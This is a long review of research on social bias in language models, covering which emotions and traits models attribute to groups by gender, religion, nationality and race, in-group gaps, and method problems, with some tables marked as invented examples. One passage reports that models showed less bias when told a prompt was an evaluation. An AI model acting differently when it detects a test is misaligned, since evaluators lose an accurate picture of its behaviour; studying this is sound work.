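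Fourteen dimensions covered between 88 and 94 percent of the answers. Warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness) together covered about 54 percent for ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 percent for Llama 3. The table gives the average percentage of answers about each of the eight most common dimensions. The percentages overlap because a word can belong to more than one dimension.

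| Dimension | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Assertiveness | 14.2 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| Morality | 15.8 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 24.7 |
| Sociability | 15.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| Status | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Political and religious beliefs | 6.9 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Appearance | 8.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Emotion | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |

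The emotion row bears most closely on mind, but it is a small part of what either people or models produced. It also mixes primary and secondary emotions, so "unhappy" counts the same as "remorseful" would. The figures are averages over all the categories, though ChatGPT's words for poor people were often about emotion. Nicolas and Caliskan have published their data, so another researcher could sort the emotion words into primary and secondary and compare the groups.

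Nicolas and Caliskan also asked each model to rate from 1 to 5 how positively American society views each group, and tested how well the 50 words predicted the rating. (They had to use the aligned version of Llama 3 because the base model often gave no answer.) The favorability of the words alone explained 24 percent of the variation for ChatGPT, 28 percent for Mixtral and 29 percent for Llama 3. Adding the scores on the separate dimensions raised these figures to 53, 43 and 34 percent.

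Some parts of warmth and competence were among the best predictors of the overall evaluation, but none was strong. In ChatGPT, the overall evaluation correlated with morality at 0.24, ability at 0.12, sociability at 0.09 and assertiveness at 0.02. Status and emotion, which belong to neither warmth nor competence, each correlated with it at 0.11. In Mixtral, ability and morality both correlated with it at a little over 0.2.

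Newer models also produce mixed stereotypes. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on Chinese regional identities. The models tended to give lower competence ratings to the identities they rated as warmer. Like people's ratings of warmth and competence, these ratings concern character rather than mental capacities.

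### When equal ratings hide a difference

If a researcher did ask a current model to rate the minds of two nationalities, both would probably get top marks. This result would be hard to interpret, because any healthy adult can feel pain, remember things and plan ahead, so 7 out of 7 is the correct answer for adults of every nationality. The sixteen agents ranged from a jellyfish to an adult human, which left plenty of room for their ratings to differ. Adults from two countries would probably both be rated near the top of the scale, where a small difference between them would not show.

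Models may not rate some groups at all. When Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT for words about Black people, it produced only warnings about bias, so they had to drop the category from their ChatGPT analysis. Models are most likely to refuse when asked about groups that people often stereotype, so a study that leaves out refusals loses the groups most important to its question.

A rating can also miss differences in emphasis. According to Nicolas and Caliskan, Americans rate nurses and doctors about equally high on warmth and on competence. But when people describe these groups in their own words, they mostly mention nurses' warmth and doctors' competence. ChatGPT likewise used words about sociability more often for women than for men, although its words for both were about equally favorable.

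Models also shift their ratings toward whatever sounds good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people. Each model answered once after being told to be honest and once after being told to make the best possible impression. In one format, the model rated 60 statements separately. In the other, it saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which one described the person better, and by how much. The researchers chose the pairs so that both statements were almost equally desirable.

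When Okada and colleagues told nine models to make a good impression, separate ratings of all five personality traits shifted significantly in the desirable direction in every model. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts (five traits in nine models) were significant. The pairs recovered the invented people's assigned personalities somewhat less well, but they also yielded half as many answers. The study tested personality and not views of groups, so it shows how easily separate ratings can shift under instruction, but not how far a model shifts its ratings of nationalities when nobody tells it to.

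The wording of a test can have a similar effect without any such instruction. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models short prompts about a person with a physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how probable "he", "she" and "they" were as that person's pronoun. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. In most models, these changes moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. The more a prompt looked like a test of gender bias, the more probable "they" became and the less probable "he". When Gao and Kreiss edited the prompts of two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, the bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed.

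The models may have recognized the test and behaved better, though Gao and Kreiss don't claim this. Models may instead have learned from their training text that neutral pronouns are common in discussions of gender bias, so that a prompt resembling those discussions makes "they" more probable. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, provides more direct evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. In its Donation Bet task, adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. Without the note, most models had shown few signs of recognizing the test, though the summaries of their reasoning may have left some out.

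Still, models don't always give equal ratings when asked openly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports ratings of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed in multiethnic communities, and of another variety of Dutch. For social class, the ratings of the two differed by more than 40 points on average in six models, while another model had a gap of 10 points in the opposite direction. Instructing the models to answer as users of Straattaal narrowed the gap by about 12 points. The gaps may be so large because developers have trained models to avoid disparaging ethnic groups but have paid less attention to ways of speaking. If so, a direct question about the speakers' ethnic group might produce no gap.

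### Making the model choose

A forced comparison avoids the ceiling, because two groups can't both come first. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate how capable people from countries A and B are of feeling regret and pain. Then the researcher asks 200 times which of the two is more capable of each, and requires an answer. Country A comes first in half of the prompts, in case the model favors whichever option it reads first. These are invented results:

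| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, rated from 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pain, rated from 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chosen as more capable of regret | 140 times | 60 times |
| Chosen as more capable of pain | 100 times | 100 times |

The ratings suggest that the model treats the two countries alike. The choices show that it attributes regret, but not pain, more readily to people from A. To rule out a mere preference for people from A, the researcher would also have to ask about an undesirable secondary emotion such as contempt, as in a test on people.

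Forced choices have the opposite weakness to ratings, since they can make a small difference look large. If a model gives A a probability of 51 percent and B 49 percent, and is set to always produce the most likely answer, it will choose A every time. Gao and Kreiss found that counting a model's choices often exaggerated shifts compared with measuring the probabilities directly. Researchers should therefore report the probabilities when they have access to them. Even then, the result only ranks the two countries. It can't show that the model denies regret to people from B, because the model might attribute a great deal of regret to people from both.

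Gray and colleagues' original survey already used comparisons, whereas the sixteen-agent preprint switched to separate ratings. A researcher could keep the survey but replace its thirteen characters with thirteen people who differ only in nationality. This would take 78 comparisons for each of the 18 capacities, or 1,404 in all, and twice as many if each pair were shown in both orders. The researcher should also remove the midpoint of the survey's five-point scale, because it would let a model rate every pair as equal.

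## Which emotions models assign to people of different gender, religion and nationality

Several teams have compared groups by describing an event to a model and asking for the one emotion a person from a given group would feel. They mostly used events that real people described decades ago. This method can show differences that ratings miss, because a model may give two nationalities the highest rating for their capacity for regret but still choose different emotions for them when it can name only one.

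### The same event for different people

The events come from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), which psychologists published in 1994. They asked about 3,000 people in many countries to describe situations in which they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame. The survey contains 7,665 descriptions, split almost equally among the seven emotions. One description reads "When I had a serious argument with a dear person".

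To use the survey on a language model, a researcher assigns the model an identity with a persona prompt, such as "You are a man", then describes an event and asks for the main emotion the model would feel, in a single word. The researcher repeats this with only the identity changed, for example to "You are a woman". After doing this for thousands of events, the researcher counts how often each emotion word appears for each identity. Because the events are the same for both identities, a consistent difference in the counts comes from the identity. Researchers usually try three wordings of the persona prompt, in case one of them happens to produce the difference.

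The model can answer with any word, including ones outside the survey's seven, such as "pride" or "nostalgia". That makes it possible to look for three kinds of difference, which are easy to confuse. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers for each of four groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Sadness | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
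| Guilt | 10 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Pride | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| All secondary emotions (guilt and pride) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Effective number of emotions | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The last row gives the effective number of emotions, which measures how varied the answers are. It is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of answers that each emotion receives. It equals 4 when a model uses four emotions equally often, and 1 when it always gives the same answer.

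A model might assign one group different emotions, a narrower range of emotions, or fewer secondary emotions than another group. A stereotype could produce any of these results, but only the third resembles infrahumanization.

### Different emotions

There is a lot of evidence that models assign different emotions to different groups. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, compared men and women in GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all of them models that newer ones have long since replaced. They used 7,586 events and obtained 212,936 usable one-word answers. These are the totals for some of the most common emotions:

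| Emotion | Answering as a man | Answering as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Guilt | 5,967 | 6,420 |
| Shame | 5,053 | 4,933 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Regret | 3,631 | 2,611 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

The size of the gaps varied widely between models. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral did so 3,109 and 2,608 times. Of the events for which a model gave anger to a man, it also gave anger to a woman in 53 percent. In many of the others, it gave her sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. When the researchers asked Llama 2 7B to explain its answers about the argument with a dear person, it said that the man felt wronged and wanted to defend himself, while the woman felt that the relationship had suffered.

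These differences might be accurate if men and women do react differently. To check this, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had Llama 2 13B choose from the survey's seven emotions and compared its choices with the emotions respondents had reported. Answering as a man, the model chose anger for 93 percent of the events that had made respondents angry, but only 51 percent of its "anger" answers were correct. Answering as a woman, it chose anger for only 49 percent of those events. It chose sadness for 98 percent of the events that had made respondents sad, but also for so many others that only 46 percent of its "sadness" answers were correct.

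The researchers conclude that the model's answers reflect stereotypes rather than the respondents' experience. This is a fair conclusion about the individual events, but the comparison can't show how often men and women get angry in daily life, because the survey asked people for examples of every emotion.

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) used the same design for 110 nationalities, 22 from each of five United Nations regions. It tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. On the whole, the models attributed more shame to people from the Asia-Pacific region, more fear, joy and disappointment to Africans, more embarrassment and regret to Western Europeans, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern Europeans. For the event "After a big fight with my parents", Gemma answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian.

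Nearly all of the differences between regions were statistically significant, but with about half a million prompts per region for each model, even a trivial difference would be significant.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the answers of respondents from 16 countries. The models did well on joy and sadness for every country. On average, they chose shame for 20 percent of the events in which Americans and Australians had reported shame, but for 65 percent of those from Malawi. For guilt, the figures ranged from 47 percent for China to 87 percent for Australia. Respondents in each country described different events, so the events, rather than the nationalities, may explain some of this variation. The models didn't consistently reserve shame and guilt, the survey's two secondary emotions, for Western people, since they chose shame less often for Americans who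 had reported it than for Chinese respondents who had, though the reverse was true of guilt.

More recent models also assign emotions differently by race. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, October 2026) replaced the survey's events with 600 news headlines, half of them false. The researchers told GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano to pretend to be someone such as a 25-year-old Black man or a 60-year-old White woman. Each model rated its reaction to each headline on six scales with three options each, such as happy, neutral or unhappy. The researchers tried all six orders of the options and kept a rating only if at least four orders produced the same answer. They showed each headline both with and without a label that called it confirmed true or confirmed false.

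Reactions differed significantly (in the statistical sense) between Black and White personas in 84 comparisons across models, scales and conditions. The Black persona's reaction was more negative in 82 of them. Both exceptions came from Claude, after it was told that a headline was false.

The models gave Black personas less positive ratings than White personas even on headlines that didn't concern race, immigration or policing. Two of the researchers coded all 600 headlines by topic and found 42 on those subjects. On the other 558, the odds that a Black persona would get a more positive rating were typically 0.59 times the odds for a White persona, compared with 0.61 times on the 42. This makes it more likely that the models generally associate Black people with negative feelings than that they were predicting Black readers would find news about racism or policing more upsetting. AlDahoul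 and colleagues note that some of the largest gaps concerned anger, which matches an old stereotype, but they don't claim to have shown that the models learned that stereotype.

Portraying a persona as unhappier, angrier and more afraid is stereotyping, but it doesn't deny anyone a mind, because such a persona has no less feeling than a cheerful one.

### A narrower range

Some of the clearest examples of a narrow emotional range involve religion. In a second 2024 study, *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues had seven models each take on 19 identities. These were cultural, practising and devout versions of a Buddhist, Catholic, Hindu, Jew, Muslim and Protestant, and one person without a religion. Across 7,586 events and three wordings of the persona prompt, the models made 3,026,814 emotion attributions.

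All seven models strongly associated Buddhists with compassion. Mistral 7B gave compassion as the main emotion in 69 percent of prompts about devout Buddhists (15,624 of 22,758), compared with 14 percent for devout Catholics. For GPT-4o, the figures were 50 and 6 percent. The events were the same for every group and included exams, insults, deaths and crowded buses, so it would be unusual for a person to respond mostly with compassion.

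Llama 3 8B often assigned people a religious or cultural term instead of an ordinary English emotion word. It assigned *khushu* (humility before God) to Muslims, *krodha* (Sanskrit for anger) to Hindus, and *kvetch* (Yiddish for complaining) to Jews. It used "kvetch" for about a fifth of the prompts for practising Jews. For the events where it assigned *khushu* to practising Muslims, it assigned non-religious people emotions such as frustration and sadness.

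These answers could partly reflect knowledge of Buddhism, which values compassion and, like other religions, teaches people which emotions to cultivate. But the researchers argue that Buddhism values love, joy and equanimity just as highly, and the models seldom assigned these to Buddhists. The answers for Hindus are even harder to explain as knowledge of the religion. Llama 2 often assigned them *ahimsa*, the principle of nonviolence, while Llama 3 assigned them anger, which Hindu teaching discourages.

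In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first studied how models relate 135 emotion words to one another. After each of 5,000 short situations, they measured how probable a model found each word as the name of the emotion involved. If "joy" is probable wherever "optimism" is, but the reverse holds much less reliably, the model treats optimism as a kind of joy. Connecting the words this way produces a tree, and larger Llama models had deeper trees with more branches.

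The researchers then had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotions without using the emotion's name. They asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion in each scenario from the point of view of a person with a given identity. Answering as a physically disabled person, the model chose "frustration" for 26.5 percent of the scenarios, though it was the right answer for only 0.7 percent. For Asian personas, the model often labelled anger, fear and sadness as shame, and for Hindu personas it often labelled negative emotions as guilt.

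Without any persona, the model named the exact emotion in only 15.2 percent of the scenarios, though it named the right broad family (love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness or fear) in 87.1 percent. Some confusion between similar emotion words is therefore normal, but that would not lead the model to give the same word for a quarter of all scenarios.

This task also differs from the ISEAR design because the model names the emotion that a disabled person would see in a situation, which may differ from what that person would feel. The result therefore reflects both how perceptive the model makes the person seem and how varied it makes their feelings.

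Okawa and colleagues also gave 60 people one scenario for each emotion and asked them to choose among the six families. Some of the model's errors matched human ones. For example, both Black participants and the model's Black personas tended to mistake fear for anger, though the tendency was stronger in the participants. The study had only 16 Black participants and reported no comparison for disability, so it is unclear whether disabled people would see so much frustration.

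A model's answers may also vary too little for every group. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans from an earlier study. These people had rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions in four everyday situations. The researchers had each model answer the same questions 190 times as an American, a Mexican and a Chilean.

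They then computed how many points on the scale people and models effectively used, with the same formula as in the invented example above. A pool of respondents that used all six points equally often would score 6.

| | United States | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Average of the six models | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The models' answers varied least for Americans, presumably the group best represented in their training text. These figures measure variety in the strength of an emotion, not in the kinds of emotion. Still, they show why a narrow range for one group is weak evidence of prejudice unless the researcher also measures the range for other groups. The narrow range for disabled and Buddhist personas clearly stands out in that comparison, since the models assigned one emotion to no other group in either study to the same degree.

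The same study shows that the language of the prompt can create a difference between groups. In the human study, the Latin Americans were more expressive overall than the European Americans, but Gemini, DeepSeek and a third model, Phi 4, portrayed the European Americans as more expressive. The Mexican and Chilean prompts were in Spanish, as in the human study. When the researchers switched them to English, Gemini and DeepSeek portrayed the Latin Americans as more expressive.

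European Americans had expressed emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that bring people closer together, such as guilt and friendly feelings. All six models, however, gave them more of the emotions that bring people together. This mismatch was harder to remove than the previous one, and asking for a direct choice between two emotions changed it only in Gemini.

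### Do models give any group fewer secondary emotions?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly in a language model. Hou and colleagues compared in-groups with out-groups, but only on the intensity of an emotion.

The existing studies contain some indirect evidence, and much of it points away from infrahumanization. Compassion, guilt and shame are all secondary (uniquely human) emotions. A model that attributes compassion to Buddhists, guilt to Hindus and shame to Asians narrows each group's emotional range by giving it more of one such emotion.

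The gender study's published counts also allow a rough check of whether models attribute complex emotions to men more often than to women. The result depends on which emotion words are counted, as it does in studies of people. Guilt, shame, pride and regret account for 17,926 answers for men and 15,356 for women. Adding embarrassment, disappointment, gratitude and empathy, which also need some thought about oneself or others, brings the totals to about 29,600 for men and 29,500 for women.

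GPT-4o's answers in the religion study show the same problem for two groups of believers. It answered all of the prompts, so the counts are easy to compare:

| Emotion | Practising Catholics | Practising Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 3,459 | 2,083 |
| Regret | 709 | 2,409 |
| Gratitude | 1,719 | 2,608 |
| Total | 5,887 | 7,100 |

Guilt alone would suggest that GPT-4o gives Muslims less of an inner life than Catholics, but the other two emotions suggest the opposite. The model may have assigned regret instead of guilt in some events, since a person who has done something wrong could feel either. *Divine LLaMAs* distinguishes basic emotions such as anger and fear from more complex ones such as guilt, pride and gratitude, but does not compare the totals for the two kinds.

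The survey makes a clean test difficult. Of its seven emotions, only guilt and shame usually count as secondary, and both are unpleasant. If a model assigns one group less guilt for events such as lying to a parent, it may be portraying that group as less capable of guilt or as having less to feel guilty about. Similarly, assigning a group more guilt could be a compliment or an accusation. Hope and tenderness might help separate these readings, but the survey didn't include events that had made people feel either emotion. It also left out undesirable secondary emotions such as contempt and arrogance.

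AlDahoul and colleagues' headline study can't fill this gap, because none of its six scales measures a secondary emotion. Three of them touch on agency, since they measure whether the persona feels confident or confused, protected or controlled, and mentally sharp or exhausted. But anyone can feel temporarily confused by a headline without lacking the capacity to think.

Another difficulty is that the models could give only one word per event, so each emotion they chose displaced another. GPT-4o answered with gratitude 618 times for cultural Muslim personas and 3,112 times for devout ones, while joy fell from 881 answers to 482. The model may attribute both feelings to devout Muslims and name the one it associates more closely with religion, so the fall doesn't show that it treats them as less capable of joy. A count of primary and secondary emotions would still record the shift as a loss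 of primary emotions and a gain in secondary ones.

Refusals can distort the counts further. In Llama 2 13B, 55.6 percent of the answers for Jewish personas and 31.8 percent of those for Muslim ones opened with a refusal. Llama 3.2 refused 27 percent of its prompts for North Koreans, even when the event was a father's return home after a long illness. These refusals probably come from safety training rather than from a judgment about North Koreans' feelings, but they lower the counts of every kind of emotion for that group. It is safer to compare shares of the answered prompts than raw counts, provided that the model doesn't refuse some kinds of event more than others.

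Finally, a model given a persona prompt answers as the person who has the feeling, for example as a Hindu describing his or her own emotions, and not as an outsider judging them. For a closer test, a researcher could describe someone in the third person, such as a Hindu man who has missed his daughter's wedding, and ask separately how likely he is to feel regret, contempt, happiness and anger. The model could then rate both regret and anger as likely, so a lower rating for regret would no longer be a side effect of choosing another emotion.

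## How strongly models say in-group and out-group members feel

A language model has no in-group unless the prompt supplies one, which researchers have done in two main ways. Some give the model a persona, such as "You are a person from Brazil", and then ask how Brazilians and other people feel. Others have the model continue a sentence that begins "We are" or "They are", without naming either group.

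A persona prompt shows how the model portrays a Brazilian's view of other people, while the prompts "We are" and "They are" show how it continues text by an unspecified person speaking for a group.

### Perceivers and experiencers

Hou and colleagues used personas to compare how strongly models say in-group and out-group members feel. They called the persona the "perceiver" and the person who had the feeling the "experiencer". In a typical prompt, they told the model that it was a White person, described a situation in which a Black person had felt sad, and asked how sad that person had felt, from 0 to 100.

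The researchers used 18 terms for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, 21 nationalities and five religions. Within each category, they tested every combination of perceiver and experiencer on the same 6,050 events from a newer English collection modeled on the ISEAR survey. They also varied the wording of the prompt in seven ways. In total, this required about 37 million answers from each of the four models.

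The results for each category form a matrix, where each cell holds one perceiver-experiencer pair's average rating over all events. Hou and colleagues normalized each cell by subtracting the average of all the cells and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the cells vary. Their gap score, δ, is the average normalized value of the in-group cells minus that of the out-group cells. A positive δ means the model rates feelings as stronger when the perceiver and the experiencer belong to the same group.

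An invented example with two countries shows what δ measures:

| | Experiencer from A | Experiencer from B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver from A | 72 | 69 |
| Perceiver from B | 69 | 70 |

The in-group cells average 71 and the out-group cells 69, a gap of 2 points out of 100. The standard deviation of the four cells is about 1.22, so δ is 2 / 1.22, or about 1.63. If the in-group cells were 90 and 70 and both out-group cells were 60, the gap would be 20 points, but the standard deviation would also be ten times larger and δ would still be 1.63. A high δ therefore shows that group membership accounts for much of the variation between cells, but not that the variation is large.

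Hou and colleagues report the standard deviation for every matrix, and multiplying δ by it gives the gap in points. The table shows δ for the default prompt, with this gap in brackets.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 (27) | 2.40 (29) | 1.97 (37) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 (5.2) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
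| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | -0.19 (-0.2) |

Hou and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each matrix 10,000 times to find out how large δ could be by chance. Ten of the twelve values in the table lie outside the range that covers 95 percent of the shuffled results. The exceptions are the religion scores for Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of the gaps are real, but only Llama 3.1 8B has large ones. In Mistral and the larger Llama model, the in-group and out-group differ by less than one point out of 100. All four models date from 2024, and Llama 3.1 8B is among the smallest.

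Llama 3.1 8B also gave unusually low ratings. Every event came from someone who had reported feeling the emotion, and the other three models rated these feelings at 71 to 80 on average, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 42 to 49. When Hou and colleagues told it to answer in strict accordance with a nationality, its average fell to 21 and the gap widened to about 74 points. An average of 21 is hard to take seriously as an estimate of how people felt. The model may sometimes have rated how far its persona shared the feeling, though Hou and colleagues didn't test this. Rewriting the events in the third person cut its default gaps to about 13 points for race, 17 for nationality and 22 for religion.

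Some of the model's answers draw on knowledge of conflicts between groups. The lowest rating for any pair of nationalities, about 11 points, was for a Palestinian perceiver judging an Israeli experiencer, and ratings were also low for Ukrainian perceivers judging Russians. The events included everyday joys and disappointments unrelated to war.

A gap of this kind might accurately reflect human bias, because people do treat their own group differently. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) found that commenters on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly expressed more warmth and understanding toward posters of their own gender. But expressing warmth is different from judging how strongly someone feels, and Hou and colleagues did not have people do the same task as the models. It is therefore unknown whether a gap of 29 points exaggerates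 human bias or a gap of 0.3 points understates it.

### A possible test of secondary emotions

Hou and colleagues averaged over twelve emotions, so their scores can't show whether the gap is larger for secondary emotions, such as guilt, shame and pride, than for primary ones, such as anger, fear, joy and sadness. But the twelve include all of these, and they have published their data, so another researcher could calculate the gap for each emotion separately. The collection should have enough events for this, with 550 for pride and 275 each for guilt and shame. (The paper gives 225 for guilt and shame, but its total of 6,050 events implies 275.)

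Such a test would still have two weaknesses. The list has no undesirable secondary emotion, so a larger gap for pride and guilt might reflect a preference for the in-group. The prompt also states which emotion the person felt, so a model can rate an out-group member's guilt as mild but cannot leave it out, as the mainland Spaniards could when they picked words for Canary Islanders.

### Less feeling for some groups, whoever is judging

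The matrix also shows whether a model attributes weaker feelings to one group regardless of which persona it adopts, which bears more directly on whether models attribute less mind to some groups. Of the four racial groups, Llama 3.1 8B rated the feelings of Asian experiencers lowest and those of Hispanic experiencers highest. It gave the highest ratings when it adopted a White persona and the lowest when it adopted a Black persona.

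Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, found something similar without giving the model an identity. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, 300 events from ISEAR together with a description of the user reporting the event. The 315 descriptions combined ages, genders and cultures, and some left out one or more of these. Since only the user was described, the study had no in-group, and any differences were between kinds of users.

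Malik and colleagues had the models name the user's emotion, then used a dictionary to convert each word into strengths of eight basic emotions, from 0 to 1. All four models attributed the weakest emotions to users from what the World Values Survey calls Confucian cultures, which include China and Japan. Adding such a culture to the user's description lowered Llama 3 70B's anger score by 0.035 when culture was the only trait given, and by 0.041 when the description could also include age and gender.

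These shifts are small, and the dictionary makes them hard to interpret. It gives "angry" an anger score of 0.824, and "ashamed" no anger but a sadness score of 0.719. A user's anger score therefore falls if the model answers "ashamed" instead of "angry". Okawa and colleagues found that another Llama model often labelled anger as shame for Asian personas. If the same thing happened here, the model attributed less anger to the users but more shame, a secondary emotion, which an infrahumanization test would count in their favor.

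Malik and colleagues also scored the replies that the models wrote to each user for how warm they were, how well they interpreted the situation, and how far they explored feelings the user hadn't mentioned. Users from Confucian cultures again got the lowest scores in all four models. Replies to them typically used words such as "filial" and "piety", and Malik and colleagues argue that the models emphasized culture at the expense of emotion. This difference in treatment could matter to someone who turns to a chatbot in distress, but a cooler reply doesn't show that the model attributes less feeling to the person.

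### Does a persona push the other side away?

Before the study by Hou and colleagues, *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving a model an identity makes it agree more with its own group's values or less with the other group's. ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 rated their agreement with statements of individualism and collectivism from 1 to 9, first without a persona and then as someone who attached great importance to one of the two. ChatGPT's agreement with the persona's own values rose by 1.15 points on average, while its agreement with the opposing values fell by 3.96. The fall was 3.45 times as large as the rise for ChatGPT, 5.18 times for Gemini and 1.84 times for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models have a strong bias against out-groups.

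Much of this imbalance may come from the limits of the scale. In English, ChatGPT's agreement with individualism started at 7.00, so it could rise by only 2 points. It rose by 1.49, or 75 percent of that. Agreement with collectivism started at 7.37, so it could fall by 6.37 points. It fell by 3.96, or 62 percent of that.

In their next study, *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in politics. They had GPT-4o rate its agreement with Republican and Democratic statements from -3 to 3. Giving it a Republican persona raised its agreement with the Republican statements from -1.53 to 0.90 and lowered its agreement with the Democratic ones from 2.43 to -0.54. These shifts are 54 and 55 percent of the largest possible, so the persona moved the model toward the Republican statements about as much as away from the Democratic ones.

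The persona prompts also nearly supplied the answers. The Republican one included the belief that government should provide fewer services, and the shifts were much smaller when the prompt contained only the party's name or only the belief. Rejecting Democrats' policies while playing a Republican is also different from attributing less feeling to Democrats.

When GPT-4o wasn't assigned a party, it agreed with the Democratic statements and disagreed with the Republican ones. It did the same when the prompt told it to answer as a "Human". A model without a persona can therefore lean toward one group's views, so researchers can't treat its answers as those of a neutral observer.

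### "We are" and "They are"

The second method needs no persona. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 sentences from each of 77 models, 1,000 beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue the two words, 52 wrote sentences that were significantly more positive after "We are", and 50 wrote sentences that were significantly more negative after "They are".

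Hu and colleagues made the same comparison in web text written by people and in real conversations with chatbots. They also trained three families of older models further on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans. The table shows how much the odds of a positive sentence rise with "We are" and how much the odds of a negative one rise with "They are".

| Source of the sentences | "We are": positive | "They are": negative |
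|---|---|---|
| Models continuing the two words | 93% | 115% |
| Web text by people | 68% | 70% |
| Three model families before training on tweets | 86% | 83% |
| The same families after training on tweets | 361% | 550% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in real conversations | 86% | 158% |

Further training on the tweets made the models' sentences about "them" far more hostile. When Hu and colleagues first removed the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets, GPT-2 ended up about as biased as it had been before the training, or less. This is good evidence that the bias comes from the training text.

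Models trained to follow instructions were less negative about "them" than base models of the same family, but about as positive about "us". Models trained on people's preferences were both less negative about "them" and less positive about "us". This second result is less certain because the preference-trained models received a different prompt, a random sentence from the web followed by an instruction to write one beginning "We are" or "They are". Among the few models that could handle both prompts, switching prompts reduced the bias in some and increased it in one, so part of the apparent effect of preference training may come from the prompt.

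In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues applied the same method to newer models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Grok 3, and found a similar pattern of positive associations with in-groups and negative ones with out-groups.

In a follow-up, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the bias inside four older base models. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference in tone between "we" and "they". Disrupting the 1 percent of connections that contributed most reduced the bias by 3 to 36 percent, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 10 percent for connections chosen at random. But it also badly damaged the models' general language ability. The connections behind positive text about "us" only partly overlapped with those behind negative text about "them";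 in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 33 percent. The researchers say that none of this means that a model has a social identity.

Tone is also a poor measure of how much mind a sentence attributes to people. "They are ashamed of what they did" would probably count as negative and "They are fast and strong" as positive, although the first attributes a secondary emotion and the second mentions only physical traits that animals also have. Some of the positive tone after "We are" may come from businesses and clubs advertising themselves, since they write a good deal of the web's text about "us". To test for infrahumanization this way, a researcher would have to count the emotions in the sentences instead of measuring their tone.

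### What makes a group the model's own

Recent experiments give models an in-group in other ways. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) treats agents with similar personas as members of the same group. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had agents from six model families interact for 500 turns and found that they trusted their own group more when they could see group labels.

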